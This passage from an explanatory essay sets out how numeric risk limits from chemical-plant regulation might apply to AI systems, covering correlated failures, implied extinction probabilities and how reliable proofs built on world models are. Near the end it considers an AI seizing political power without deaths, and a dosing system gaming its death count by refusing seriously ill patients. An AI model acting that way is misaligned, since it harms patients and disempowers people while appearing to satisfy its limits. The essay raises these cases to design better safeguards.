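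Copies that can fail together should therefore share one allowance, whoever owns them. The unit the limit applies to would include every copy that depends on the same AI model, database or software update, and companies would have to tell the regulator about these dependencies. HSE's unit for chemical plants, one company's activity at one site, would not work here. A regulator could divide a national limit among systems that are independent, as Dutch engineers did for industrial sites.

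Individual risk also adds up across systems. If separate AI systems control a person's medicine, car and heating, and each uses the full allowance of 1 in a million, the person's total risk is 3 in a million. None of the three developers can check that total alone. A regulator could give each type of system a fraction of the allowance, but would have to guess how many types one person will use.

The limit also has to apply per year rather than per release. Otherwise, a developer that released a new version every month could use the full allowance 12 times a year.

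### What the limits imply for human extinction

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote partly in response to warnings that advanced AI could threaten human survival. With about 8 billion people alive, each kind of limit implies a maximum probability of extinction:

| Limit | Maximum chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| British individual maximum for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch individual limit | 1 in a million |
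| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion |
| British line extended at slope 1: 0.01/N | about 1 in 10¹² |
| Dutch line: 0.001/N² | about 1 in 10²³ |

A limit on individual risk also caps the probability of extinction, because extinction would kill every individual and so nobody's risk can be lower than that probability. The cap is loose, because a limit of 1 in a million per year would still allow 8,000 expected deaths a year and a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction per century. If 1,000 independent AI systems each reached that limit, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 1,000 per year.

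The two F-N lines are much stricter, but they differ by a factor of more than 10 billion. That difference comes from extending the lines to extinction, when they were drawn for chemical accidents. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Its criterion starts at 50 deaths, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people.

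The reasoning behind the British line also doesn't apply to extinction. Ministers could call the risk at Canvey Island just tolerable because the country would survive an accident there. Extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild and would prevent all future generations, a loss that a count of deaths leaves out. A separate limit for extinction therefore needs its own justification. The individual limit can still serve as a ceiling, since each person's claim not to be killed is at least as strong when everyone else would die too.

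### Are the probabilities credible?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls estimates of the risk from AI "highly unreliable", and a formal proof does not solve this problem, because it is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

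Suppose each step is a day and ε is 1 in a million. The chance that the model is wrong at some point in the year could be about 1 in 2,700. This is 37 times the Dutch limit for ten or more deaths, so a proof that the system meets the limit in the model would not show that it meets the limit in reality. For the limit at 10,000 or more deaths, ε would have to be below about 1 in 36 trillion. No developer could show that a model of patients, nurses and software was that reliable.

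*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that verifiers can analyse, and cites research in which the error from simplifying a model can be measured. A verifier could add that error to the calculated risk, making the result less likely to understate the risk. However, even an error of 1 in 1,000 would far exceed either Dutch limit.

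Translating the limit into a formula can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. For instance, "No patient's risk may exceed 1 in a million" could become a limit on the average risk, which Design X would pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models by noting that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. Writing the assumptions down lets regulators and outsiders challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and having a backup system ready. This could work for Design X, since repeated deaths among patients with the same condition would soon look suspicious if somebody recorded the condition. But the fault in Design Z might give no warning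 before it killed 10,000 people.

A developer can avoid relying on some of these probabilities. When HSE is very uncertain about how likely an event is, it assumes the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. For the dosing system, the developer could assume that every version has a fatal fault and let each version treat no more than 1,000 patients. If a fault kills 1% of them, about ten people die, however often faults occur. The developer would still have to make sure that the versions did not share a database.

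Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar guarantees for the near future, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These guarantees are easier to defend than a proof that a disaster will happen less than once in 100 billion years. But they don't replace an individual limit, because limiting the number of patients doesn't protect the few who have the rare condition.

### Harms other than death

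An AI system that took political power from everyone without killing anybody would meet all three caps, because D would be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues count permanent disempowerment among the dangers of advanced AI, so a specification based only on deaths would miss part of what they want to prevent.

The formulas could also cover nonfatal injuries if the world model assigned a severity Hᵢ between 0 and 1 to whatever happens to person i, rather than recording only whether that person dies. The specification would then cap P(Hᵢ ≥ h) for each level of severity h, with a lower cap for kidney failure than for a day of nausea. To limit the total harm as well, the specification's author would have to decide how many kidney failures are as bad as one death. Separate caps for each kind of injury would avoid that comparison, but the list could become very long. The loss of a functioning democracy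 would still need its own variable, because it is more than a collection of injuries to individuals.

A capable system may find ways to improve any count the specification uses without making people safer. If the world model attributes a death to the dosing system only when the patient received a dose, the system could meet its limits by refusing to treat anyone who is seriously ill. The model therefore has to include what happens to patients the system refuses to treat, and how they would have fared with reasonable treatment.

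Somebody also has to choose the harms and the numbers. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first on its list of ten gaps in AI regulation. Ammann is interested in ways for people with different attitudes to risk to deliberate and bargain over a specification. In the dosing example, they would have to agree on more than the number of deaths. The patients with the rare condition have reason to insist on a low r, while a health minister who would answer for 10,000 deaths in one year has more reason to care about C and α.
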